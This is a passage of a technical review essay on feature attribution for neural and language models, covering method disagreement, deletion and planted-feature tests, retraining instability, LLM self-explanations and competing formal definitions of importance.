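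Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and their results support this. Their alternatives are less convincing. They suggest checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task at hand, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness. They also hope to construct toy data with a single correct ranking, but even the simple three-word example has several.

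### The number of words to compare

Readers mostly look at the most strongly coloured tokens, so many researchers compare only the k highest-scoring ones. Krishna and others did this in 2022, in the paper that named the "disagreement problem", and found considerable disagreement on tables, texts and images. For text, they set k to 11, a quarter of the average length in their data. With a fixed k, agreement depends on the length of the text. In a text of 15 tokens, the top 11 from two methods must share at least seven tokens, even if both methods choose at random.

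In 2023, Kamp and colleagues studied the effect of k, the number of tokens each method selects, using six methods and a DistilBERT model trained on pairs of sentences. They define a token's relevance as the share of methods that select it. Their measure, agreement@k, is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selects. If two methods each select four tokens and have two in common, they select six different tokens, two with a relevance of 1 and four with 0.5, so the average is 0.67. The lowest possible value for two methods is 0.5, so 0.6 indicates weak agreement.

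LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially for small k. This makes sense because both methods summarise the effects of removing many combinations of words. Agreement was lowest in comparisons involving gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Krishna and others had reported the opposite, that gradient-based methods agreed more than methods that remove words.

Kamp and colleagues proposed selecting the tokens that form peaks, meaning those that score higher than both their neighbours and the average for the text, instead of using a fixed k. On average, this selected 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Agreement improved slightly for the methods that had done worst. For gradient × input, agreement summed over its comparisons with the other methods was 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. Some of the improvement may come from the larger selections, since agreement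 generally rises with k.

Studies of how well attribution methods agree with people have also produced contradictory results. According to Kamp and colleagues, Atanasova and others (2020) found that gradient-based methods match human judgments better than methods that remove words, while Attanasio and others (2022), studying misogyny detection, found the reverse. In Kamp and colleagues' own data, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient agreed best with the words that annotators had highlighted, and the other gradient-based methods did worse. "Gradient-based" is therefore too broad a category. Some of these methods measure sensitivity and others measure shares of the output, so the group's average depends on which methods a study includes. Agreement with people also depends on whether the model uses the words that people would use, which can vary with the task and the training run.

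### Names, word classes and phrases

Even a single method's name can be misleading. Kamp and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. They called the version without it "Integrated Gradient". This version gives average slopes, which don't add up to the output. They called the version with it "Integrated Gradient × Input", which is the method other papers call Integrated Gradients. Someone who used method names to match their results with those of Neely and colleagues would be comparing different quantities.

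In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for linguistic causes of disagreement, and the distinction turned out to matter. They counted the kinds of words among the top four tokens chosen by the same six methods. The methods formed two groups. About 10% of the tokens chosen by gradient × input and the two versions of Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks. LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient had preferences closer to those of the human annotators. Of 36 comparisons between the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while no comparison within a group did. Integrated Gradients with the multiplication fell roughly between the two groups, and its preferences did not differ significantly from those of SHAP, which also divides the output among the tokens.

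Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model used the punctuation. Each text normally consists of two sentences that end in full stops, so a full stop doesn't help predict the label. They suggest that some methods find the right part of a sentence but not the exact token. This is plausible, but to be sure that the punctuation had no effect, one would have to change it and run the model again.

In one of their examples, no two methods selected the same four tokens out of 13, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one selection. But most methods selected at least one token from "are standing" and one from "are unloading". Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared phrases, counting a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token, and found that the methods differed less at this level.

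Some of this improvement would occur by chance, because the average text in their data has about 24 tokens but only 15 phrases. If two methods each choose four items at random, they will share on average about 17% of their choices when the items are tokens and 27% when they are phrases. Still, someone who only wants to know which part of a sentence mattered has less reason to worry about disagreement than the token-level figures suggest.

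### Koenen and Wright's argument

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explain the model better than others. They divide the methods into four groups:

- **Prediction-sensitive methods**, such as the plain gradient, measure sensitivity.
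- **Fixed-reference methods**, such as gradient × input and LRP, estimate each feature's part in the output, usually relative to zero.
- **Reference-based methods**, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the user choose the baseline.
- **Shapley-based methods**, such as Deep-SHAP, average the results over many baselines taken from the data.

They illustrate the groups with an outcome that depends on four features, plus random noise:

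Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄

The averages of the features are 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose that a network has learned this formula perfectly, and take a case with the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 1. The exact scores are:

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, average values as baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
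| Average over many baselines | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

No row contains an error, even though X₂ ties for first place in the second row, is first in the third, and scores 0 in the last two. It contributes 2 points compared with zero, but nothing compared with an average case because its value is exactly average.

In the main simulations, Koenen and Wright trained networks on data with 12 features, each with a separate effect on the outcome. They knew the true effect of every feature in every case. For each feature, they calculated how closely its attribution scores followed its true effects across 1,000 test cases, and they repeated each simulation 200 times. Shapley-based methods did well, as did reference-based methods that used average values as the baseline. Gradient × input did well for linear effects but much worse for others. The plain gradient failed, and its scores for categorical features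 sometimes rose when the true effects fell.

The plain gradient did much better in another test, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. Each method was judged by how many of its ten highest-scoring features in each case were among those 10. For linear effects and categories, the plain gradient separated features that affected the outcome from those that didn't almost perfectly. A feature with no effect has a slope near zero everywhere, so sensitivity is a good guide to whether a feature matters at all. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with average baselines did worse here than in the main simulations, possibly because a feature with a strong effect scores near zero when its value is near the average.

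Koenen and Wright blame the disagreement mainly on baselines, because most methods followed the true effects well when the data were prepared in the standard way. But they measure correlation across cases, which ignores constant shifts in a feature's scores, and such shifts can change the ranking within a case. For example, the scores of X₂ equal its values with a zero baseline and its values minus 2 with an average baseline. The two lists of scores correlate perfectly across cases, yet in any given case X₂ may rank first with one baseline and last with the other. The simulations therefore show how methods can track the same effects and still produce different rankings, but not that the rankings are interchangeable.

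### From tables to text

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulated features are uncorrelated and do not interact. This makes the argument hard to apply to language. When every feature has a separate effect, removal effects, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are all identical for the same baseline. They differ in the three-word example only because "superb" and "brilliant" are redundant. The simulations therefore leave out one of the main reasons why methods disagree about text, which is that words interact, as when "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

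The measure is also hard to apply to text. In a table, X₂ means the same thing in every row, so one can compare its scores with its true effects across rows. The third token of a text has no such fixed meaning, because it is a different word in each text. One could collect the scores of a single word, such as "superb", from many reviews, but its effect would depend on the words around it.

Koenen and Wright tested only dense networks, whose layers add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to each sum. They point out that attention modules also contain dense layers, but these layers don't include the multiplications in attention that make attribution difficult. Neely and colleagues found a large difference between how well Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed in DistilBERT and how well they agreed in the BiLSTM. If baselines explained most of the disagreement, the two methods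 should have agreed about equally well in both models.

Settings matter a great deal for text. In Nguyen's experiment, the ranking changed considerably when the target was a token's probability instead of its logit. A study that leaves such a choice to its software's defaults can report disagreement that has little to do with the methods it compares.

### Disagreement after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, keep the method the same and compare different training runs. They proved that a ranking of features cannot have all of these properties when features are correlated and play interchangeable roles:

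- **Faithful:** it orders the features of each model by that model's own scores.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it orders every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

The proof starts with two equally good models that score the same pair of features in opposite orders. A stable ranking has to put the pair in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them unless it declares a tie. Showing that such models exist is harder. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as good. They recommend averaging the scores over about 25 models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain.

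Correlation alone does not cause the problem. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on a breast tumour dataset and ranked the features by their average SHAP scores. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of 2%, because one feature was clearly more important.

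With neural networks on the same dataset, they also compared retraining with estimation error. They first kept one network and repeated the SHAP estimate 20 times with different random samples, and then trained 20 networks. They called a pair of features unstable if its flip rate was above 10%:

| What varied | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| The SHAP estimate, with 50 background samples | 47 (11%) |
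| The SHAP estimate, with 200 background samples | 18 (4%) |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) |

The last figure may be too high. Caraker and colleagues warn that their training runs generally used different splits of the data, so the test cases varied too. In a similar experiment with decision trees, using the same test cases reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. Even so, retraining probably had a much larger effect here than estimation error.

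The evidence for language models is much weaker. In one test, Caraker and colleagues made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention parameters, and ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% were unstable. In another test, they trained DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds, and only 14.5% of pairs were unstable. No whole number of pairs out of 59 gives 14.5%, so the two tests probably used different sets of pairs.

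The 14.5% figure is the better guide to ordinary retraining. The noise changed the parameters by about 0.02, while training changed them by about 0.001, and the noisy variants may not work as well as the original. The rankings of whole sentences correlated at 0.96 after training and at 0.64 for the noisy variants. With only five models, though, the flip rate of a pair such as "not" and "bad" depends on one or two of them.

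Caraker and colleagues also stress that attention weights are not SHAP values and that their proof does not formally cover transformers. They describe the result as suggestive. A test on newsgroup posts used a simpler model based on word counts. Across 50 training runs, the top word, where readers look first, was unstable in 60% of the posts, even though the full rankings were very similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.905.

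Attribution scores that change after retraining may all be correct. If one training run produces a model that uses "superb" and another produces one that uses "brilliant", the two models' attribution scores should differ. An average over many models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but someone who wants to know why one model rejected a text still needs that model's scores.

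### What deletion tests reward

Agreement cannot show which of two methods is right, so many researchers test each method separately by deleting words. Two popular tests come from DeYoung and others (2020). Both start from the words with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | top words alone)

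A good set of top words has high comprehensiveness, because the model needs them, and low sufficiency, because they are enough by themselves.

For the review with all three words, f can replace the probability. Ranking by single removals puts "enjoyable" first and either "superb" or "brilliant" second. Ranking by logical relevance puts "superb" and "brilliant" first and "enjoyable" last.

| Test | Fall in f, removal ranking | Fall in f, logical ranking | Which ranking does better |
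|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top word | 0.5 | 0 | Removal |
| Delete the top two words | 0.5 | 1.0 | Logical |
| Keep only the top word | 1.0 | 0.5 | Logical |
| Keep only the top two words | 0 | 0.5 | Removal |

Deleting the top-ranked word measures that word's removal effect, so a ranking by removal effects is bound to score highest. Deleting two words can remove both members of a redundant pair, which favours the ranking that puts the pair first. Researchers often average the results over several numbers of words. Here, both rankings average 0.5 on both tests, which would suggest that neither is better.

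The result also depends on the target. If the test records only whether the label changes, the ranking by logical relevance never does worse than the other. Deleting its top two words changes the label, and its top word alone is enough to keep the label positive, while neither is true of the other ranking.

Zhou and colleagues criticise deletion tests for mishandling redundant features, and they object to tests that retrain the model without the top features. If a model uses only x₁ but a retrained model can do equally well with x₂, removing x₁ won't lower accuracy, and the test will wrongly reject an explanation that ranks x₁ highest.

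### A softer way to delete

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, also point out that the standard tests give two methods the same result if they choose the same top words, even if their scores are very different. They therefore delete only part of each token's embedding. For comprehensiveness, they delete each coordinate with a probability equal to the token's score, so a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of deletion. For sufficiency, they keep each coordinate with that probability instead.

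This uses all the scores and avoids having to choose how many words to remove. It also adds an assumption, because the size of a score now determines how much of the token is removed. Methods that only rank tokens don't provide such a scale, and testing removal effects measured in logits requires converting them to numbers between 0 and 1 first. Different conversions will remove different amounts of each token.

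Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by checking how often each one rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores, using five methods and four text datasets. The softer tests did clearly better, raising the rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Even the best test rated the real scores higher only about half the time. Ties may explain some of this, because the tests count any rise in probability as no change.

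The tests also ranked the attribution methods differently. By this measure, DeepLIFT came first of the five with soft comprehensiveness (0.561), fourth with standard comprehensiveness (0.372) and last with soft sufficiency (0.441). All four tests are meant to measure faithfulness, but comprehensiveness measures whether a model needs certain words, while sufficiency measures whether those words are enough. A method can therefore do well on one and badly on the other even if neither test is flawed.

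### Large language models and their own explanations

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared explanations for three large language models on ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The scores came from three kinds of sources:

- **The language model itself.** The prompt asked for a score for each word or field but did not say how to work it out.
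- **LEMON.** This variant of LIME masks or replaces parts of the records. Its scores are the coefficients of the linear fit.
- **CERTA.** This method copies values from other records until the answer changes. The score of a field is the share of these changes in which its value was different. If the answer changed 20 times and the camera's model name was different in 16 of them, the name scores 0.8.

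Teofili and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking features and checking how far the model's performance fell. They found that the language models' own scores were weakly faithful and that the other methods' scores were significantly more trustworthy. LEMON and CERTA have an advantage in this test because they also work by changing the input and observing the output. A language model whose scores reflect a different meaning of "importance" could do badly for that reason alone.

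The other results don't depend on masking, and they support the same conclusion. The language models' explanations often changed with the prompting strategy, and they fitted poorly with evidence about which changes to the records would reverse the answer. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, the answers were largely inconsistent. There may be no definite quantity that these scores measure. Because the more reliable methods need many calls to the model, Teofili and colleagues also built a hybrid, ELLMER, which uses the models' explanations to decide which changes to try first. It reached similar quality to the established methods at up to a tenth of the cost.

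### Tests with planted features

Zhou and colleagues built datasets for which they knew what features an accurate model had to use. In one experiment, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. Nothing else in a review could predict its label, so a classifier with over 97% accuracy must have relied on the articles.

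Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the classifier's attention weight, with an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs. This is strong evidence that these weights are a poor guide to the words a model uses. It doesn't show that the model made little use of the information in the articles, because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes the weights.

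A harder version split each review in half, with articles that matched the label in one half and decoys in the other. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points across training runs. In one run, only the informative articles had received attention, but this pattern did not hold up when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and other words received 75.4%, which leaves 12.6% for the decoys.

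Zhou and colleagues also tested models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version. With decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but one of the two models often chose decoys and missed informative articles. Since each model's classifier receives only the selected words, the selection must contain what the classifier used, but it may also contain much that the classifier did not use.

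Planted features are better than deletion tests at catching scores that are wrong under any definition. They are less helpful for deciding how much of the total score each word should get. If the planted feature is the articles in a review, and all ten are "the", removing any one of them may not change the output, so each could have a removal effect of 0. A test that requires the articles to receive nearly all of the total score would then count against removal effects, even though they are exact.

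The difficulty becomes explicit in an experiment with pictures of birds. Zhou and colleagues marked all pictures of one class, for example with a watermark, and kept each picture's original label with probability r. If r is 0.5, only the mark predicts the new label, so it should receive the whole score. If r is 0.8, the bird itself is informative too, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard answer for the mark's correct share. They chose Shapley values, with accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect classifier, the calculation goes as follows:

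- With neither the mark nor the bird, accuracy is 0.5. With the mark, it is 1, whether or not the bird is visible. With the bird alone, it is at most r.
- The mark adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second, an average of at least (1.5 − r)/2.
- The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, so the mark's share is at least 1.5 − r.

With r = 0.8, the mark should therefore receive at least 70% of the score. SHAP scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but the scores for other kinds of marks showed no such trend. If the standard were removal effects instead, the mark should receive 100% for any r below 1, because hiding it lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by at least 1 − r, while hiding the bird does not lower accuracy as long as the mark is visible.

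## Proposals for defining the terms

Zhou and colleagues had to decide what share of the attribution a watermark should receive before they could grade attribution methods on their bird pictures. Many comparisons require a similar decision, and researchers have proposed several ways to make it less arbitrary. Some want one formal definition for the whole field. Others want a separate name for each meaning, and others would let authors define importance as they like, provided they disclose how.

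### One formal definition

Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, look for a definition that could underlie all attribution methods. They write that a feature's "responsibility" for a prediction, which other papers call relevance or importance, is ill-defined. They start from two principles that they think all methods share. The first is that what counts as responsible depends on the task, and the second is that scores have to separate features that contribute from features that don't.

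Under one proposed definition, a prediction depends on a set of features if every input in the data with the same values for those features has the same label. The explanation is the smallest such set. This resembles the minimal sufficient sets of logic-based explainability but considers only inputs that occur in the data. "Superb" can therefore be sufficient for a positive label if "hardly superb" never occurs in the data.

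Real data are noisy, so Afchar and colleagues add a tolerance. For a numerical output, they ask how much the output still varies among inputs that share the values in a set, and they accept the set if this variance is at most η. Suppose each word of the three-word example appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. For the review with all three words, the variance of f is:

| Words whose presence we know | Remaining variance of f |
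|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| "enjoyable" | 0.1875 |
| "superb" or "brilliant" | 0.0625 |
| "enjoyable" and one of the other two | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0, the smallest sets consist of "enjoyable" and one of the other words. With 0.1, "superb" or "brilliant" alone is enough, and "enjoyable" is no longer in any of them. With 0.2, any single word is enough. Afchar and colleagues accept that there is "no one-relaxation-fits-all rule", so two researchers who use their definition with different tolerances can disagree about "enjoyable".

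They tested existing methods on artificial data for which they knew the smallest set. In 1,000 tasks where this set could contain several features, one version of Shapley values found it in 74.3% of cases, the plain gradient in 26.5% and Integrated Gradients in 18.5%. Much of the failure may come from turning scores into a yes-or-no answer. In simpler tasks with only one responsible feature, applying a threshold to the gradient scores selected exactly that feature 33.5% of the time, but the feature had the top score 87.8% of the time.

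The tests also exclude cases with two equally small correct sets, because most methods cannot handle them. This removes redundant pairs such as "superb" and "brilliant", which cause much of the difficulty with text. The definition requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which Afchar and colleagues knew because they had generated the data. Nobody knows this distribution for English reviews.

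In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define attribution without requiring either completeness or that a feature with no effect anywhere score 0. They keep a third common requirement, linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. They argue that the three requirements together are too restrictive because they push every method towards gradient × input. But their limit on how far a method can depart from gradient × input grows with the number of inputs and the curvature of the model, so it is very loose for a language model.

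Their construction starts with models that output 1 if the input lies inside a box and 0 otherwise. Many small boxes can together approximate any continuous model, so the scores chosen for the boxes determine the scores for all such models. This step also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both violate this assumption, because a tiny ripple in the output can have a steep slope.

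Every score that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, or in general an integral:

score of feature j = ∫ f(y) dμ(y)

Here μ gives a weight to each possible input y, and these weights can differ between features and between the inputs under study. In the simplest version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary. With the reviews described above, each of the three words then scores 1.25. But a fourth word that the scorer doesn't use, such as "delightful", scores 1, which is the average of f. That score would mislead anyone who expects an unused word to score 0.

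The scores also depend on the weights. If the other words vary evenly over all fractions between 0 and 1, "enjoyable" scores 1.33 and the other two score 1.25. Taimeskhanov and Garreau say that in their framework "doing feature attribution is equivalent to choosing a family of measures", meaning the weights μ, but their abstract still calls the resulting scores both "importance" and "influence".

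*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes another definition, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the positive label. The proposals for a single definition therefore disagree even on the three-word example. Those with a tolerance or a set of weights also require the user to choose these values, which is much like choosing a baseline.

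### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give another reason not to build a standard on completeness. They consider people who use scores to predict the effect of changing one feature, for example whether a higher credit score would improve someone's chance of a loan. Their theorem applies under four conditions:

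- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, for every model, input and baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- **A continuous feature.** The feature can take every value in a neighbourhood of its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to possible values outside this neighbourhood.
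- **A rich class of models.** For each behaviour in question, the class contains every model that behaves this way inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Now take any two behaviours, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. For any test that uses only the attribution scores,

chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

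where each chance is the one for the least favourable model. A coin flip already reaches 1.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 1, its baseline is 0, and three models all output 0 when the feature is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The first model's output rises steadily, the second's climbs to 1.2 when the feature is 0.8 and then falls, and the third's reaches 1 when the feature is 0.8 and stays there. Completeness requires a score of 1 in every case, so the score cannot show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The slopes at 1 do show this, because they are 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always show whether the output responds to a feature if the changes are small enough.

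For larger changes the gradient can fail, so they recommend running the model on many nearby inputs, which can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs detect a given level of dependence more than 90% of the time.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five datasets of tables and three of images, none of which contained text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

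Whether the theorem applies to text depends on how one represents a word. If the representation only marks the word as present or absent, it has two values and the theorem does not cover it. The coordinates of an embedding are continuous, so the theorem can apply to them, but someone who wants to know what happens without a word can remove that word and run the model.

The theorem does not rule out a standard definition. A standard could consistently require both completeness and linearity, since Shapley values satisfy both. Readers could not rely on its scores to predict the effects of small changes, but the scores would still be suitable for dividing up an insurance premium. Sarpong and Commey go too far when they summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small list of intuitive properties, and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

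Giving up completeness does not by itself solve the problem either. For the three models above, the simplest version of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's score is the output at 1, which is the same for all three. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should first define the task and then look for a method that performs it.

A new definition would also not remove the instability that Caraker and colleagues proved for correlated features. Their four-line core argument, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean 4, applies to any score whose ranking of features can flip between equally good models.

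### Several named definitions

In *Null importance*, the statisticians Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye ask what would make a feature irrelevant, rather than looking for one correct definition of importance. They call each answer a "null importance", by analogy with the null hypothesis, and distinguish functional, statistical, predictive (or "risk-based") and causal versions.

The table applies these to two words from the three-word example, assuming that the words occur independently and that a film is good exactly when its review contains "superb" or "brilliant". The outcome is whether the film is good.

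| Version | A feature is irrelevant if ... | "superb" | "enjoyable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, everywhere | the model's output never depends on it | relevant | relevant |
| Functional, near one input | small changes to it leave the output as it is (here, for the review with all three words) | irrelevant | relevant |
| Statistical, marginal | it says nothing about the outcome by itself | relevant | irrelevant |
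| Statistical, conditional | it adds nothing to what the other features say about the outcome | relevant | irrelevant |
| Predictive | the best model of a given type does as well without it | relevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | changing it would not change the outcome | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The causal row has the same entry twice because rewriting a review doesn't improve a film. The functional rows describe the scorer, which uses "enjoyable", while the statistical and predictive rows depend on the data. Kohavi and John call a feature "strongly relevant" if it is relevant in the conditional sense.

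Raskutti and his co-authors show how much the versions can differ with two identical features, X₂ = X₁, and the outcome Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂. Anyone who knows one feature learns nothing more about Y from the other, so each is irrelevant in the conditional sense. But a model that computes ½x₁ + ½x₂ uses both. If x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. An analyst who discarded both features because each was conditionally irrelevant would lose all information about Y.

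They also prove conditions under which the versions agree. For example, conditional irrelevance matches functional irrelevance if the model reproduces the outcome exactly, no feature is determined by the others, and the features and model are smooth enough. Text rarely comes close to meeting these conditions, since writers repeat themselves and many words are predictable from their neighbours.

### Targeting and identifying irrelevance

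A method targets one of these versions if it is meant to detect that kind of irrelevance. It identifies the version only if its exact score is zero when the feature is irrelevant in that sense and nonzero otherwise. Leave-one-covariate-out does both for the predictive version, because it compares the best achievable loss with and without a feature, which is how that version defines irrelevance.

Integrated Gradients targets functional irrelevance, but *Null importance* proves only one direction. If the output doesn't depend on a feature along the path from the baseline to the input, the feature scores 0. The reverse can fail because positive and negative slopes cancel. Suppose a scorer for comedies responds to "mildly" (x₁) and "funny" (x₂):

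f = x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

A model scores "mildly funny" 1 and "funny" alone 2. With a baseline of zero, the slope for "mildly" is 1 − 2·x₂, where x₂ is the input for "funny". This slope falls from 1 to −1 along the path and averages 0, so Integrated Gradients gives "mildly" 0 and "funny" 1. Yet deleting "mildly" doubles the score, so Integrated Gradients can give a word zero even when the model doesn't ignore it.

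The distinction also matters for suppressor variables, such as the generosity of a film's reviewer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. A suppressor is irrelevant in the marginal sense but relevant in the functional sense. Integrated Gradients targets functional relevance, so giving a suppressor a non-zero score is not an error by that standard.

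This kind of mismatch can affect scientific conclusions. Raskutti and his co-authors used 461 samples to train a model to distinguish two types of tumour, then examined it with twelve methods. Integrated Gradients rated the protein beta-catenin highly because the predicted probability changes abruptly at certain levels of it. Knockoffs, a method for testing conditional relevance, did not detect it. The reverse was true of one microRNA, which knockoffs scored highly although the model's predictions hardly varied with it. The Integrated Gradients ranking would mislead a biologist looking for a molecule with unique information about the tumour type.

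They therefore advise researchers not to swap methods or benchmark them against each other unless the methods target the same version of irrelevance. By this rule, many published comparisons should not have put gradients, LIME and attention weights in a single ranking. The advice is sound when the benchmark's standard is one of the competing quantities, such as a removal effect, but too strict when the standard comes from a practical task. For example, a developer who has planted a shortcut word in the training data can reasonably ask which of several very different methods finds it.

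The framework has gaps when applied to text. It mainly explains what a score of zero means, but in a large language model almost every token has some effect, and readers of a heat map usually want to compare scores such as 0.4 and 0.2. It also treats features one at a time. Handling redundant words such as "superb" and "brilliant" would require considering sets of features, which Raskutti and his co-authors mention as a future extension.

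### Five choices and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey accept that definitions will vary and ask authors to state them. They trace the differences between methods to five choices:

| Choice | Question | Where it matters, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What do we compare the input with? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
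| Path | What route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, single removals |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

They conclude from this that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This warning is useful but too strong. Two methods that share all these choices will often compute the same quantity, so any remaining difference may be estimation error. Comparing methods that make different choices can also be informative about the model. For example, if "superb" has a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5, another word can probably take its place.

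Their checklist has ten items, R1 to R10. Sarpong and Commey fill it in for a credit-risk model and an image classifier. Here it is for a token attribution, the scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 that Integrated Gradients gives the review with all three words:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and target | The three-word scorer, written by hand without training data; the target is f = 1.5 for one review, not the label |
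| R2. Features and display | Three words with one number each; signed scores, not rescaled |
| R3. Baseline | A review with none of the three words, for which f = 0 |
| R4. Value function or perturbations | An absent word has the value 0 |
| R5. Path or sampling | A straight line, with slopes at the midpoints of 100 equal steps |
| R6. Properties | Complete, linear, and equal scores for words with equal values and roles; no guarantee that a word's score never falls when a revised model gives it more effect in every context |
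| R7. Approximation | No random sampling; the scores add up to exactly 1.5 |
| R8. Sanity check | Replacing the weight of "enjoyable" with a random number changes its score to that number |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | As predictions of single removals, the scores are wrong by 0.5, 0.5 and 0 (mean squared error 0.17); lowering x1 to 0.9 moves two scores by about 0.03 |
| R10. Known problems | With "brilliant" in the baseline, the scores become 0, 0 and 0.5; the path passes through fractions of words, which no review contains |

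With these entries, anyone could reproduce the scores and see why another study got 0, 0 and 0.5. The checklist would also have exposed several ambiguities in earlier comparisons, such as whether the target was a logit or a probability.

A reader still can't tell from the ten entries whether 0.5 for each word is a good answer. It is if the question is how to divide 1.5 points fairly, but not if an editor wants to know which single word to cut without changing the score. Sarpong and Commey call the first three items "Specifying the Question", yet none of them covers what the user wants to know. R9 makes this omission worse because it requires authors to report a faithfulness measure but not to say why it suits their purpose. Integrated Gradients computed exactly what its formula requires, but the error of 0.17 makes the scores look flawed.

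The list needs another entry for generated text. R2 covers what counts as a feature, but an author could answer "tokens" without saying whether the model's own earlier words may receive scores. In Nguyen's translation example, whether "black" or the start of the French sentence ranked first depended on that choice. Sarpong and Commey treat attribution for large language models as largely an open problem and offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

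### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is that it would help readers, who usually see a heat map without a formula. If "important" always had the same meaning, they could learn it once. They are unlikely to learn the six versions in the table above, and even less likely to read ten checklist items under every figure.

A shared definition of "importance" helps only if it fits the reader's question. If the term always meant a share of the output, it would mislead an editor who wants to cut a word. If it always meant the effect of removing a word, redundant words such as "superb" and "brilliant" would get low scores. Either standard would make papers more consistent, but some readers would get a wrong answer and trust it more because the definition was standard.

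Research on algorithmic fairness is a useful precedent because it has separate names for several requirements, which *Null importance* translates into its own terms. Demographic parity requires decisions to be independent of a protected attribute such as gender, so the attribute must be irrelevant in the marginal sense. Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, so the attribute must be irrelevant in a conditional sense. Counterfactual fairness is a causal requirement. With separate names, people arguing about fairness are more likely to notice when they mean different things, although the names don't determine which requirement is right for a hiring system.

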